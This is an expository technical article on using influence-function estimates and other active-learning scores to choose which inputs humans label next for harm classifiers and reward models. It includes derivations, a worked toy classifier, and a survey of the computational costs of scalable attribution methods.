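# Using training-data influence estimates to choose what humans label next for harm classifiers and reward models

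## Why human labels must be rationed, and the methods for choosing them

Harm classifiers and reward models are machine-learning systems that stand in for human judgement. A harm classifier decides whether a text, image or conversation breaks a safety policy. A reward model scores another AI model's responses, and developers use those scores to train that model. Both learn from judgements that people make, or that AI systems make on people's behalf. People can judge only a small share of the inputs that matter, so somebody has to choose which ones they see.

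One way to choose what humans label next uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model's parameters or outputs would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They are a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the training examples that produced it. If the estimates show that very few labelled examples affect the model's output for some input, that output has little support in the training data, and the input may be worth a human's time to label. Choosing at random or by the model's own uncertainty takes much less computation, so influence estimates are worth computing only if they lead to better choices.

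### How human judgements enter the two kinds of model

A harm classifier usually runs outside the model it protects. It scores a request before a chatbot answers, and the operator's software then blocks, logs or escalates the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier, explains that the hard cases lie near the policy boundary, where an attacker and someone defending a network may ask about malware in much the same words. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until the probability of harm it computes for each text matches the text's label, so labels near the boundary help determine where the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

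Reward models typically learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the standard formulation, the reward model gives the responses scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the reward model as a cheap approximation of an expensive oversight signal. It also notes that one comparison yields at most about one bit of information, however long the person thought about it. Errors in a reward model matter more than their frequency suggests, because the model trained with it is pushed toward responses that score well, including those that do so by mistake.

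### Why labels are scarce

The most obvious limit on human labelling is money. Shah and colleagues treat the supervision budget as fixed and expect human oversight to remain too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful model. One judgement per item is also often not enough. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority of about five and a half ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time and cost several times as much.

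Applying safety policies also takes expertise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes Cisco's rules for harm categories. The document on harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. No annotator can keep that much in mind while reading, so they fall back on intuition. The rules also change often, and Berlin and Swanda consider it too expensive to retrain every group of annotators after each revision.

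Most harms are also rare in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in a thousand breaks a rule, a person must read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find a hundred violations. Berlin and Swanda avoided this in their tests by oversampling conversations that an automatic pipeline had flagged. Reading harmful material can also be distressing, which limits how much of it an employer can reasonably ask anyone to label.

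### What AI-written labels leave for people

In 2022, a research project could still have people label all its data. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier for passages in which someone comes to harm, and contractors labelled all of its training and evaluation data. They could answer "Unsure", and the researchers counted those passages as injurious to keep the classifier cautious.

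Many current classifiers learn mainly from text or labels that AI systems produce. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) popularised one method, in which a language model generates training examples from written rules about harmful and harmless topics. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses this method to generate about 1.26 million records from 46 written policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary but a different intent. Other developers collect existing examples and have an AI model relabel them. *DT-Guard* (2026) gathered 1.9 million samples from public safety datasets and relabelled them with the language model GLM-5.1. It kept the samples whose new label matched the original and ran the model three more times on the rest. The procedure also includes verification by experts.

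The change has drawbacks. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training classifiers purely on synthetic data, is based on the premise that AI-generated labels are often noisy and that synthetic sets lack variety. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, began with examples written by experts at Apple and treated every generated label as weak until they had cleaned the data. They also rewarded a text generator for producing examples that were hard for their classifier, but the generator soon produced mislabeled examples, because wrong labels are very hard to predict. A rule that picks training data for difficulty can likewise select mislabeled examples.

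Human labels are not always better than a model's. Berlin and Swanda gave the same detailed rules to three people and to three leading language models. On non-violent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. On harassment the gap was small, at 43 compared with 38. But models can agree on a wrong label because they can share a mistake. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared errors on 3,957 safety-related items. They found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of people and a model. Human labels are therefore worth having partly because people and models make different mistakes.

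People are left with a smaller and harder share of the work. They write the policies, rule on boundary cases, supply seed examples, and check cases where automatic labels conflict. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement in Uber's production system. A stronger model judges samples of live traffic without seeing the classifier's decision. Every disagreement and a sample of the agreements then go to independent adjudication before they count in the reported error rates. People review ambiguous cases and approve each policy change before it takes effect.

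Human labels must be rationed even in this reduced role. If three people each checked 1% of the HaloGuard records, they would make nearly 38,000 judgements in total, slightly more than the 35,613 that Shi and colleagues collected from 416 raters for their whole study.

### The active-learning loop

In active learning, an algorithm picks which unlabelled inputs people label next. Ilin and colleagues list active learning on real conversations as one of the three main ways to build safety datasets, along with manual collection and synthetic generation. *Active Learning* (Hino, 2020) surveys a common form, in which developers start with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. They train a model on the labelled set, then an algorithm gives every input in the pool an acquisition score, and people label the highest-scoring inputs. The developers add the new labels to the training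 set and retrain the model. They then rescore the pool, because the old scores were based on the previous model. They repeat the cycle until the budget runs out or accuracy stops rising.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and that everything above some unknown threshold breaks the policy. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen labels. An algorithm that always requests a label for the midpoint of the remaining interval needs about ten, since each label halves the interval. This result requires labels that are never wrong and a boundary that is a single point. In Hino's more realistic example, a model that classifies images of handwritten digits starts with 500 labelled images and receives 50 more at a time from a pool of 59,500. Over 100 repetitions, choosing images by scores based on the model's uncertainty reached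 a given accuracy with fewer labels than choosing at random. Hino cautions, however, that it is not evident in advance where active learning will do better.

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed researchers who work on language technology. Respondents expected active learning to stay relevant alongside large language models, but they named the same three obstacles that a similar survey found more than 15 years earlier: complicated set-up, uncertain savings and poor tools.

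The methods differ in the acquisition score they use to choose inputs. Random choice uses no score, and its advantage over the others is that the labelled set keeps the same mix of inputs as the pool. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. A classifier that puts the chance of harm at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit; at 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Ensemble disagreement selects the inputs on which several models trained on the same task disagree. Distance to labelled data turns each input into a list of numbers and selects the inputs that lie far from every labelled example, regardless of the model's prediction. Influence takes the training process into account by estimating how strongly existing labels affect a prediction or how much a new label would change the model.

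Developers usually send inputs to human labelers in batches. With any of these methods except random choice, the fifty top-ranked inputs may be fifty versions of the same request, so a workable method also has to choose inputs that differ from one another.

### Two reasons for doubt

A classifier can be unsure about a message because its training set contained almost nothing similar, in which case a few labels will probably resolve the uncertainty. It can also be unsure because people disagree about the message even after reading it carefully with the policy in front of them. More labels of the same kind will then only confirm the disagreement, but an algorithm that ranks the pool by entropy will keep selecting such messages, and money will keep going to labeling them.

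Entropy does not distinguish the two, but comparing the predictions of an ensemble sometimes does. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Hino describes, takes the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of its members' predictions. If two classifiers both put the chance of harm at 50%, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is zero. If one puts the chance at 99% and the other at 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92. The existing data are then consistent with two confident but incompatible answers, which suggests that more labels could settle which is right.

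People can disagree on labels without differing deeply in their values. Berlin and Swanda attribute much of the inconsistency in their field to rules that leave boundary cases open. Pairs of AI models given paragraph-long definitions disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, but the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 when given the full rule documents. When the rules leave a case open, whoever owns the policy should decide it, because another annotator's vote adds little.

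Selecting inputs by high entropy misses those on which the model is confident and wrong. Selecting by ensemble disagreement also misses them if all the members learned the same error from the same data.

### Proposals to direct human attention by uncertainty

Shah and colleagues propose using uncertainty to guide oversight. In their plan, cheap AI judges assess most of a model's behaviour and request further guidance when needed, which requires the judges' uncertainty to be well calibrated. Uncertainty would also guide active learning, by identifying which kinds of input the training data should cover next, and would help decide when a monitoring system passes a case to a more expensive check. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles and related techniques are hard to scale to large language models, and that standard active-learning algorithms often fail when the aim is to find inputs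 that an adversary would exploit.

Their paper lists data attribution among interpretability techniques, rates it as expensive and as giving low-confidence evidence, and recommends it particularly for debugging unexpected failures. The uses they cite include removing noisy training examples and selecting existing data for fine-tuning. They do not propose using it to decide what people should review.

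Tests of the uncertainty half of this plan have given mixed results. Jain and colleagues ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. People checked only the 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or lower. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose that threshold because it did well on the same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

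Shi and colleagues tried many more versions of the idea on eight datasets and found no average benefit. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 configurations, even the routing rule that did best on the test items in each one averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of Sonnet or people alone. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones too weakly, and a rule based on it may never send confidently wrong answers to a human reviewer. Both studies measured the effect of replacing an AI answer with a human one. Neither retrained a model on the new labels, which is how active learning is meant to help, but an entropy score would still miss the confident errors.

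### Three jobs for influence

Influence might help with labelling in three ways, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Influence estimation might identify inputs with low support, meaning that the labelled data only loosely constrain the model's prediction on them. This does not require a label for the input itself, and it could in principle reveal confident predictions that have almost no basis in the labelled data.

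An influence estimate might predict which new label would improve the model most, but this ranking differs from one based on how little support each example has in the training data. A request in a language that none of the service's users write may have very low support, yet labelling it would not help the people the classifier serves. To judge whether a label helps, developers need a validation set, a small trusted set of labelled examples that defines what "better" means. They also have to estimate the benefit before they know the label.

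The remaining job is to find old labels that are wrong. Every example already has a label, and influence estimates pick out those whose effect on the model looks suspicious so that people can recheck them. Test sets contain wrong labels too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when its classifier's remaining failures were adjudicated, most of the harmful prompts it had apparently missed turned out to be mislabelled in the benchmarks, though this result favours the developers' own product.

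## How influence functions estimate the effect of one label

The direct way to measure one label's effect on a classifier is to train the classifier with and without that label and compare the results. Doing this for every label would take a separate training run for each one. Influence functions instead estimate each label's effect using a calculation on the already trained model.

The method comes from statistics. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, and used it to examine how much small disturbances affect estimators. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg applied the idea to least-squares regression, where a few unusual cases can dominate the fit. Their book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982)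 became a standard reference. This early work used very small datasets, in one case 24 observations and 10 parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning and tested it on tens of thousands of images and on neural networks.

### From one example's weight to a prediction

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on a labelled example z. The loss is small when the prediction fits the label, and it includes any penalty on large parameters (a regulariser). Training is meant to find the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples.

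Suppose we add the loss on z to the training loss once more, multiplied by a small weight ε. Setting ε to 1/n adds one copy of the example, and setting it to −1/n removes one. The parameters that minimize the loss change as ε varies, and the influence function is the rate of that change.

At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero. For the reweighted loss, this means that

gradient of the average loss + ε × gradient of L(z, θ) = 0

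at the new minimum, whatever the value of ε. Because the left side stays at zero, its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, work through this step with the implicit function theorem. At ε = 0 it gives

H · dθ/dε + g = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z at the current parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss (H stood for entropy earlier).

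The gradient g gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the parameters. The Hessian measures how steeply the loss on the training data would rise if the parameters moved. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where this resistance is weak, the same push moves the parameters further.

Parameters are rarely of interest in themselves, so the last step is the chain rule. For any quantity f that depends smoothly on the parameters,

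df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

If f is the model's output on one message, the result is the influence of z on that prediction. If f is the loss on a validation set, the result estimates whether z makes the model better or worse on that set. *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* (Eaton, 2024) uses the regulariser as f, so the result measures how much a candidate example would change the model's complexity. In each case, multiplying the result by 1/n gives the estimated effect of one whole label.

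The derivation does not require z to be in the training set already, so the formula also applies to a proposed new label, provided someone specifies what the label would be. Changing a label is equivalent to removing one example and adding another, so the difference between their gradients replaces g.

The inverse Hessian distinguishes this calculation from a search for similar examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of each training image on one test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. When they included it, many of the 7s were harmful because, by the model's measure, they were very different from the test image. Their formula also gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly. If the model already assigns an example's label a probability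 of 99%, adding another copy of that example barely changes the model.

### Signs and units

Published influence scores use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang report the derivative of a test loss as an example gains weight, so a positive score marks an example that makes the loss worse. Sindlinger and colleagues report the effect of removal, so a positive score marks an example that supports the model's behaviour. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses the sign for its text classifiers, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Anyone who sorts a dataset by "highest influence" has to check the convention first, because the order may be reversed.

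The Hessian's scale also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. Dividing the total loss by n leaves the minimum in the same place, as Eaton notes, but it also divides every entry of the Hessian by n. With the summed loss, the estimated effect of adding one label is −H⁻¹g, with no 1/n factor. The toy classifier below uses summed losses.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes the gradient of the training loss is zero, so the parameters must be at a true minimum of that loss. If training stopped early, more training would change the parameters even with the same data, and the formula doesn't account for that change.

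The Hessian must also be invertible. Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction. If no example constrains some combination of parameters, the loss is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian.

Influence functions need a loss whose second derivatives exist and carry useful information. Koh and Liang tested them on a linear support vector machine, whose loss is made of straight segments that meet at a corner. The second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example lies to the corner, so influence considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. After Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

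Finally, a derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but adding or removing a label is a finite one. Multiplying the derivative by 1/n assumes that the effect stays linear over the whole change. This approximation is often accurate enough. For a logistic regression on ten classes of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained, and the changes in test loss closely matched the predictions. That model had 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters, or about seven examples per parameter. Neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the minimum and the curvature, so influence estimates for them need to be tested separately.

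### The version for comparisons

For a reward model, one label is a person's choice between two responses. The loss on that label is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the choice, computed from the two responses' scores with the formula given earlier. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the chosen response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score, with the subtraction done first. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts this gradient and the corresponding Hessian into the general formula and uses the total preference loss on a small validation set as f. A positive influence score here means that the label raises the validation loss.

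The factor 1 − p gives surprising choices more weight. Suppose the model scores response A two points above B, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers A. The factor is 0.12 if the person chooses A and 0.88 if they choose B. The push is therefore more than seven times as strong for B, whether the person chose it carefully or clicked it by mistake.

The gradient depends only on the difference between the two responses, so whatever they have in common cancels out. For example, if a reward model consists of a fixed network and one trainable linear layer, training it is a logistic regression on the differences between the responses' features. A dataset might contain thousands of refusals, but if both responses refuse in nearly every pair, the model can learn little from it about whether people prefer refusals to answers. Only pairs in which one response refuses and the other answers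 provide evidence of that preference.

Adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. If the model has a parameter that does only this, the loss on the comparisons does not change with that parameter, so the Hessian is not invertible without a regulariser or damping.

Min and colleagues looked for annotators' bias toward long answers by using a validation set in which the preferred responses were both helpful and short. The same training comparisons would get different influence scores if the validation set were chosen for another purpose.

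To answer the same question, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead samples many parameter settings near those of a trained reward model. It uses these samples to estimate how giving a training pair more weight would change the loss on each part of a benchmark.

### A toy harm classifier

Influence estimates can be checked exactly on a very small example. Consider a harm classifier that recognises two types of message and is trained without a regulariser. It has one independent parameter for each type, the logit, or log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of harm. Type A has 100 labels, 50 of them harmful, and type B has four, two of them harmful, so the classifier predicts a probability of 0.5 for both.

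Both types have the same entropy score, but their Hessian entries differ. Each label contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the entry for its type, so the entry is 25 for A and 1 for B. The entries linking A to B are zero, so a label of one type has no influence on the other.

Suppose a person labels one more message "harmful". The gradient of its loss with respect to the logit is p − 1 = −0.5. The estimated change in the logit is 0.5/25 = 0.02 if the message belongs to type A and 0.5/1 = 0.5 if it belongs to type B. Refitting is easy here because the best logit for each type is the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless labels. The refitted logit is ln(51/50) ≈ 0.0198 for A and ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 for B.

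| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (harmful / harmless) | 50 / 50 | 2 / 2 |
| Summed Hessian entry | 25 | 1 |
| Add a harmful label: influence estimate | +0.02 | +0.5 |
| Add a harmful label: exact refit | +0.0198 | +0.405 |
| Remove a harmful label: influence estimate | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| Remove a harmful label: exact refit | −0.0202 | −0.693 |

For an added label, the estimated effect is 1% too high in A and 23% too high in B. The estimate is accurate where data are dense but too high in the sparse regions where a developer would use it to direct labelling.

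Whether the overshoot matters depends on how the developer uses the estimate. If a type already has k harmful labels, the estimated effect of one more is 1/k and the exact effect is ln(1 + 1/k). Both fall steadily as k rises, so in this example influence ranks the types correctly even though its estimates are too large. The ranking can be wrong if the score includes another factor. For example, suppose the developer multiplies each effect by how common the type is in live traffic, and A is 22 times as common as B. B then scores higher using the estimates (0.5 against 0.44), but A scores higher using exact refitting (0.436 against 0.405).

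A label can also change the model's predictions a lot without improving them. Suppose the validation set contains one type-B message, which a trusted reviewer has marked harmful. The estimated effect of the extra harmful label is to lower the loss on this message by 0.25. Refitting the model with that label raises the predicted probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.18. But if the validation set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless type-B messages, their gradients cancel and the estimated effect on validation loss is zero. Refitting slightly increases the average loss, from 0.693 to 0.714, because a prediction of 0.5 was right for that mix.

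### Where the error comes from

The estimate overshoots mostly because it ignores the curvature that the new label adds to the loss, which reduces how far the parameters move. Koh and Liang's derivation omits this curvature because it keeps only terms proportional to ε. A Newton step includes it by using the Hessian of the changed dataset. For an added type-B label, that Hessian is 1.25, so the estimate becomes 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, close to the exact 0.405.

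For removals, the estimate is instead too small, because it still includes the removed example's curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested this on logistic regressions for images, audio and spam emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted the models, and found that influence typically underestimated the effect. Their correction divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's own curvature multiplied by its leverage, a measure of how loosely the data constrain the model at that example. The corrected estimates stayed close to the refitted results. For an added example, the same algebra gives a divisor of 1 + h. In the toy classifier, h is one divided by the number of labels of that type, so it is 0.01 for A and 0.25 for B.

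The same pattern appears in models with many more than two parameters. When Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on smaller and smaller samples of film reviews, plain influence estimates became less accurate as the number of reviews fell toward the number of parameters. On another dataset, strong regularisation restored their accuracy because the penalty supplied most of the curvature, so removing an example barely changed the curvature. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) gives a bound consistent with this result. When the removed examples are copies of a single point, the Newton estimate lies between the influence estimate and a multiple of it, and that multiple approaches 1 as regularisation increases.

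*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), by the same two researchers, proves how fast the errors grow for logistic regression on normally distributed features. When one of n examples is removed from a model with d parameters, the typical gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step scales as d^1.5/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The change being estimated scales as √d/n, so the relative error is about d/n, the number of parameters per example. The equivalent ratios in the toy example are 1/100 and 1/4, close to the overshoots of 1% and 23%, although the theorem assumes far more data than type B has.

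Influence estimates can also misrank examples where data is sparse. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives a linear regression in which removing the point with the greatest leverage changes the test prediction most, but influence ranks a different point highest. Estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still fail on such extreme points. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that, for an example that resembles no other, as leverage h approaches 1, influence captures about 2(1 − h)² of the true change in the removed example's loss, while the Newton step captures about 2(1 − h). At h = 0.9, these fractions are roughly 2% and 20%.

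Even so, a rough estimate can reveal that a group has too few training examples. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing 20 of the 24 children. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature indicating that a patient was a child.

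For logistic regression, dividing by 1 + h adds almost no computation, so a developer choosing new labels has little reason to omit the correction. The correction does not fix the estimate for a third type of message that has no labels, because the Hessian entry for that type is zero and the formula divides by it. Damping adds a constant to the entry, which makes the estimate finite but dependent on the constant chosen. A harmful label would move the logit by an estimated 5 with damping of 0.1, and by 50 with damping of 0.01.

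## What influence costs to compute on large models

The toy classifier's Hessian is easy to invert because the model has only two parameters. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, one for every pair of parameters, and takes up roughly 250 MB. Min and colleagues built a reward model from the language model Llama-3-8B using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. That still left about 42 million parameters to train. The Hessian for those parameters would take up about 7,000 TB, and inverting it would take roughly 10²³ operations.

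The influence formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to multiply the gradient of f by the inverse Hessian once, then take the dot product of the result with each example's gradient. If f is the loss on a validation set, the computationally heavy inverse-Hessian product is computed only once for the whole pool. Leverage takes more computation because it requires a separate inverse-Hessian product for each input's own gradient.

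Nearly all the methods below also need a gradient for each example. This requires a forward pass to compute the model's output and a backward pass to find how each parameter affects the loss.

### Leaving the Hessian out

The shortcut that needs the least compute, Grad-Dot, replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of two gradients. A variant, Grad-Cos, first scales both gradients to length one. TracIn adds up dot products from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

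These methods account for the direction in which a label pushes the parameters but ignore how much the other data limit that change. In the toy classifier, Grad-Dot gives an extra harmful label an effect of 0.5 on both type A, which has 100 labels, and type B, which has four, so it cannot show which type needs more labels.

Leaving out the curvature estimate saves a lot of time. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced harmful outputs of Llama-2-7B to its LoRA fine-tuning data. A standard influence function took 20.11 hours, while TracIn, which doesn't estimate curvature, took 0.52. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the influence function ran out of memory and TracIn took 5.14 hours. TracIn also ran out of memory when they trained all the parameters of the 7B model, because a single gradient then takes 25.1 GB. Their own method, RepT, took 0.43 hours in that setting.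 It doesn't estimate curvature either, and it avoids parameter gradients by comparing the model's activations, and the gradients of those activations, at one layer.

### Iterative solvers

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA (a stochastic second-order algorithm) approach the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector v through repeated corrections. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which costs at least as much as computing a gradient but does not require storing the Hessian. Conjugate gradients uses the whole training set at every step, whereas LiSSA can use small random batches. LiSSA starts with r = v and repeats

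r ← v + (I − α(H + λI)) r,

where λ is the damping and α is a constant small enough for the process to converge. The estimate is αr. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps.

In the toy classifier, with no damping and α = 1/25, the estimate for type A is exact from the start. For type B, each step removes only 4% of the remaining error, so getting within 1% of the true value takes about 110 steps. In *DataInf*, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran LiSSA for 10 steps as a baseline. After 10 steps in the toy example, the estimate for B is only 36% of its true value. Stopping early therefore understates influence most where labels are fewest. Damping speeds up convergence, but it does so by adding resistance that does not come from the data.

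Arnoldi iteration saves computation by keeping only the directions of greatest curvature. It discards the directions that the data constrain least, so it is poorly suited to measuring support. In a test on a model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for scoring as EK-FAC, which is described next.

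Iterative solvers are practical for a few validation losses but not for leverage, which needs a separate solve for each input. At 1,000 steps per input, a pool of 100,000 inputs would need 100 million steps, each taking as much compute as a gradient.

### Kronecker factoring

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses two simplifications to make the Hessian small enough to invert directly. The first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own block of the Hessian. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write influence in this layer-by-layer form and adapt all their gradient-based baselines to it.

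The second simplification applies within a single layer with M inputs and P outputs. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of the input activations and the gradients at the outputs. K-FAC assumes these two vary independently, so the block splits into an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients. Inverting these two small matrices gives the inverse of the whole block.

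The largest layers in each block of the language model Qwen2.5-7B connect 3,584 units to 18,944, so each has 68 million weights. The exact Hessian block for one such layer would have 4.6 × 10¹⁵ entries. The two factors have 372 million between them, which is still more than five times the number of weights. In *Bergson*, which describes an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) warn that uncompressed factors need many times more memory than the model's parameters.

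EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) partly corrects the second simplification. It keeps the principal directions of the two factors but replaces the factored estimates of gradient size along each combined direction with measured values. Damping adds a constant to each of these values.

The factoring happens once per trained model. After that, each product with the inverse Hessian takes a few matrix multiplications and can take about as much compute as a backward pass, so computing leverage for a whole pool becomes feasible. On the small model in the Arnoldi comparison, preparing EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, and scoring 500 candidates against one query took 3.6 seconds. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they analysed only the multilayer-perceptron layers, not the attention layers.

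### DataInf and low-rank fine-tuning

DataInf uses gradients in place of second derivatives. It treats the damped Hessian as an average of n simple matrices, one per training example, each made from that example's gradient and the damping. Inverting this average takes a lot of computation, but there is a short formula for the inverse of each matrix, so DataInf averages those inverses instead. For layers with D parameters each, computation then grows in proportion to D instead of D³, and memory in proportion to D instead of D².

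The two averages generally differ. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of a layer's parameter count, so they recommend the method for LoRA, whose layers are small.

The swap can also hide differences in support. With the exact damped Hessian and damping of 1, a new harmful label in the toy classifier would move the logit by 0.02 for type A, 0.25 for type B and 0.5 for the unlabelled third type, C. DataInf gives 0.04, 0.48 and 0.5, so type B, which has four labels, looks almost the same as type C, which has none. This happens because 100 of the 104 matrices contain only damping in B's direction, and their inverses dominate the average. Real gradients overlap more, but a developer who wants to measure support should check for this effect before relying on DataInf.

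### Compressing the gradients

Gradients also take a lot of space to store. In Min and colleagues' reward model, each gradient takes 160 MB, so 100,000 labelled comparisons would need 15.6 TB. DataInf avoids storing the gradients by computing each one at least twice.

Min and colleagues instead compress each gradient so that dot products stay approximately the same:

1. They shuffle the 42 million numbers, using the same shuffle for every gradient.
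2. They multiply each number by +1 or −1, using one random list of signs for every gradient.
3. They divide the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 numbers and add up each bin.

When two compressed gradients are multiplied, the products of matching entries keep their sign because the same random sign appears twice, while the products of mismatched entries have random signs and tend to cancel.

Compression reduces each gradient to 256 KB, so the gradients for 100,000 comparisons take up 24.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Computing and compressing them took 11.1 hours, or 0.4 seconds each, and almost all of that time went to computing. Scoring the compressed gradients with DataInf's formula then took 92.3 seconds. Uncompressed DataInf took 28.8 hours. The time saved grows when the compressed gradients are reused. Scoring the same comparisons against another validation set of 1,000 would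 take about seven minutes to compute the new gradients and a minute or two to score, whereas uncompressed DataInf would have to recompute everything.

Other methods shrink the gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The variants that need less compute compress a layer's input activations and output gradients separately before combining them. If each is compressed to 64 numbers, the layer's gradient shrinks to 4,096 numbers, however wide the layer is.

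TrackStar combines this kind of compression with a curvature estimate and a rescaling based on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters during training. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* because earlier methods were hard to run on a language model's full training data. Quirke and colleagues consider it the best suited of their methods to very large datasets. TrackStar also scales every processed gradient to length one, which makes each gradient's product with itself equal to one, so a developer who wants to measure leverage has to skip that step.

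### Following the training run

MAGIC uses the whole training run, whereas all the methods so far except TracIn use only the finished model. Bergson's documentation page *MAGIC Attribution* describes the procedure: MAGIC trains the model while saving checkpoints, computes the gradient of the evaluation loss at the end, and then carries that gradient backward through every training step. This requires neither an inverse Hessian nor the assumption that training reached a minimum.

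Saving every training step would take too much storage, so MAGIC keeps some checkpoints and recomputes the rest. For a run of N steps, the original scheme's storage grows as log N and its computation as N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a scheme whose computation grows only as N but whose storage grows as √N. With either scheme, each new evaluation loss requires another backward pass through the run.

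SOURCE is a compromise. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the Hessian and the gradients as constant within each one.

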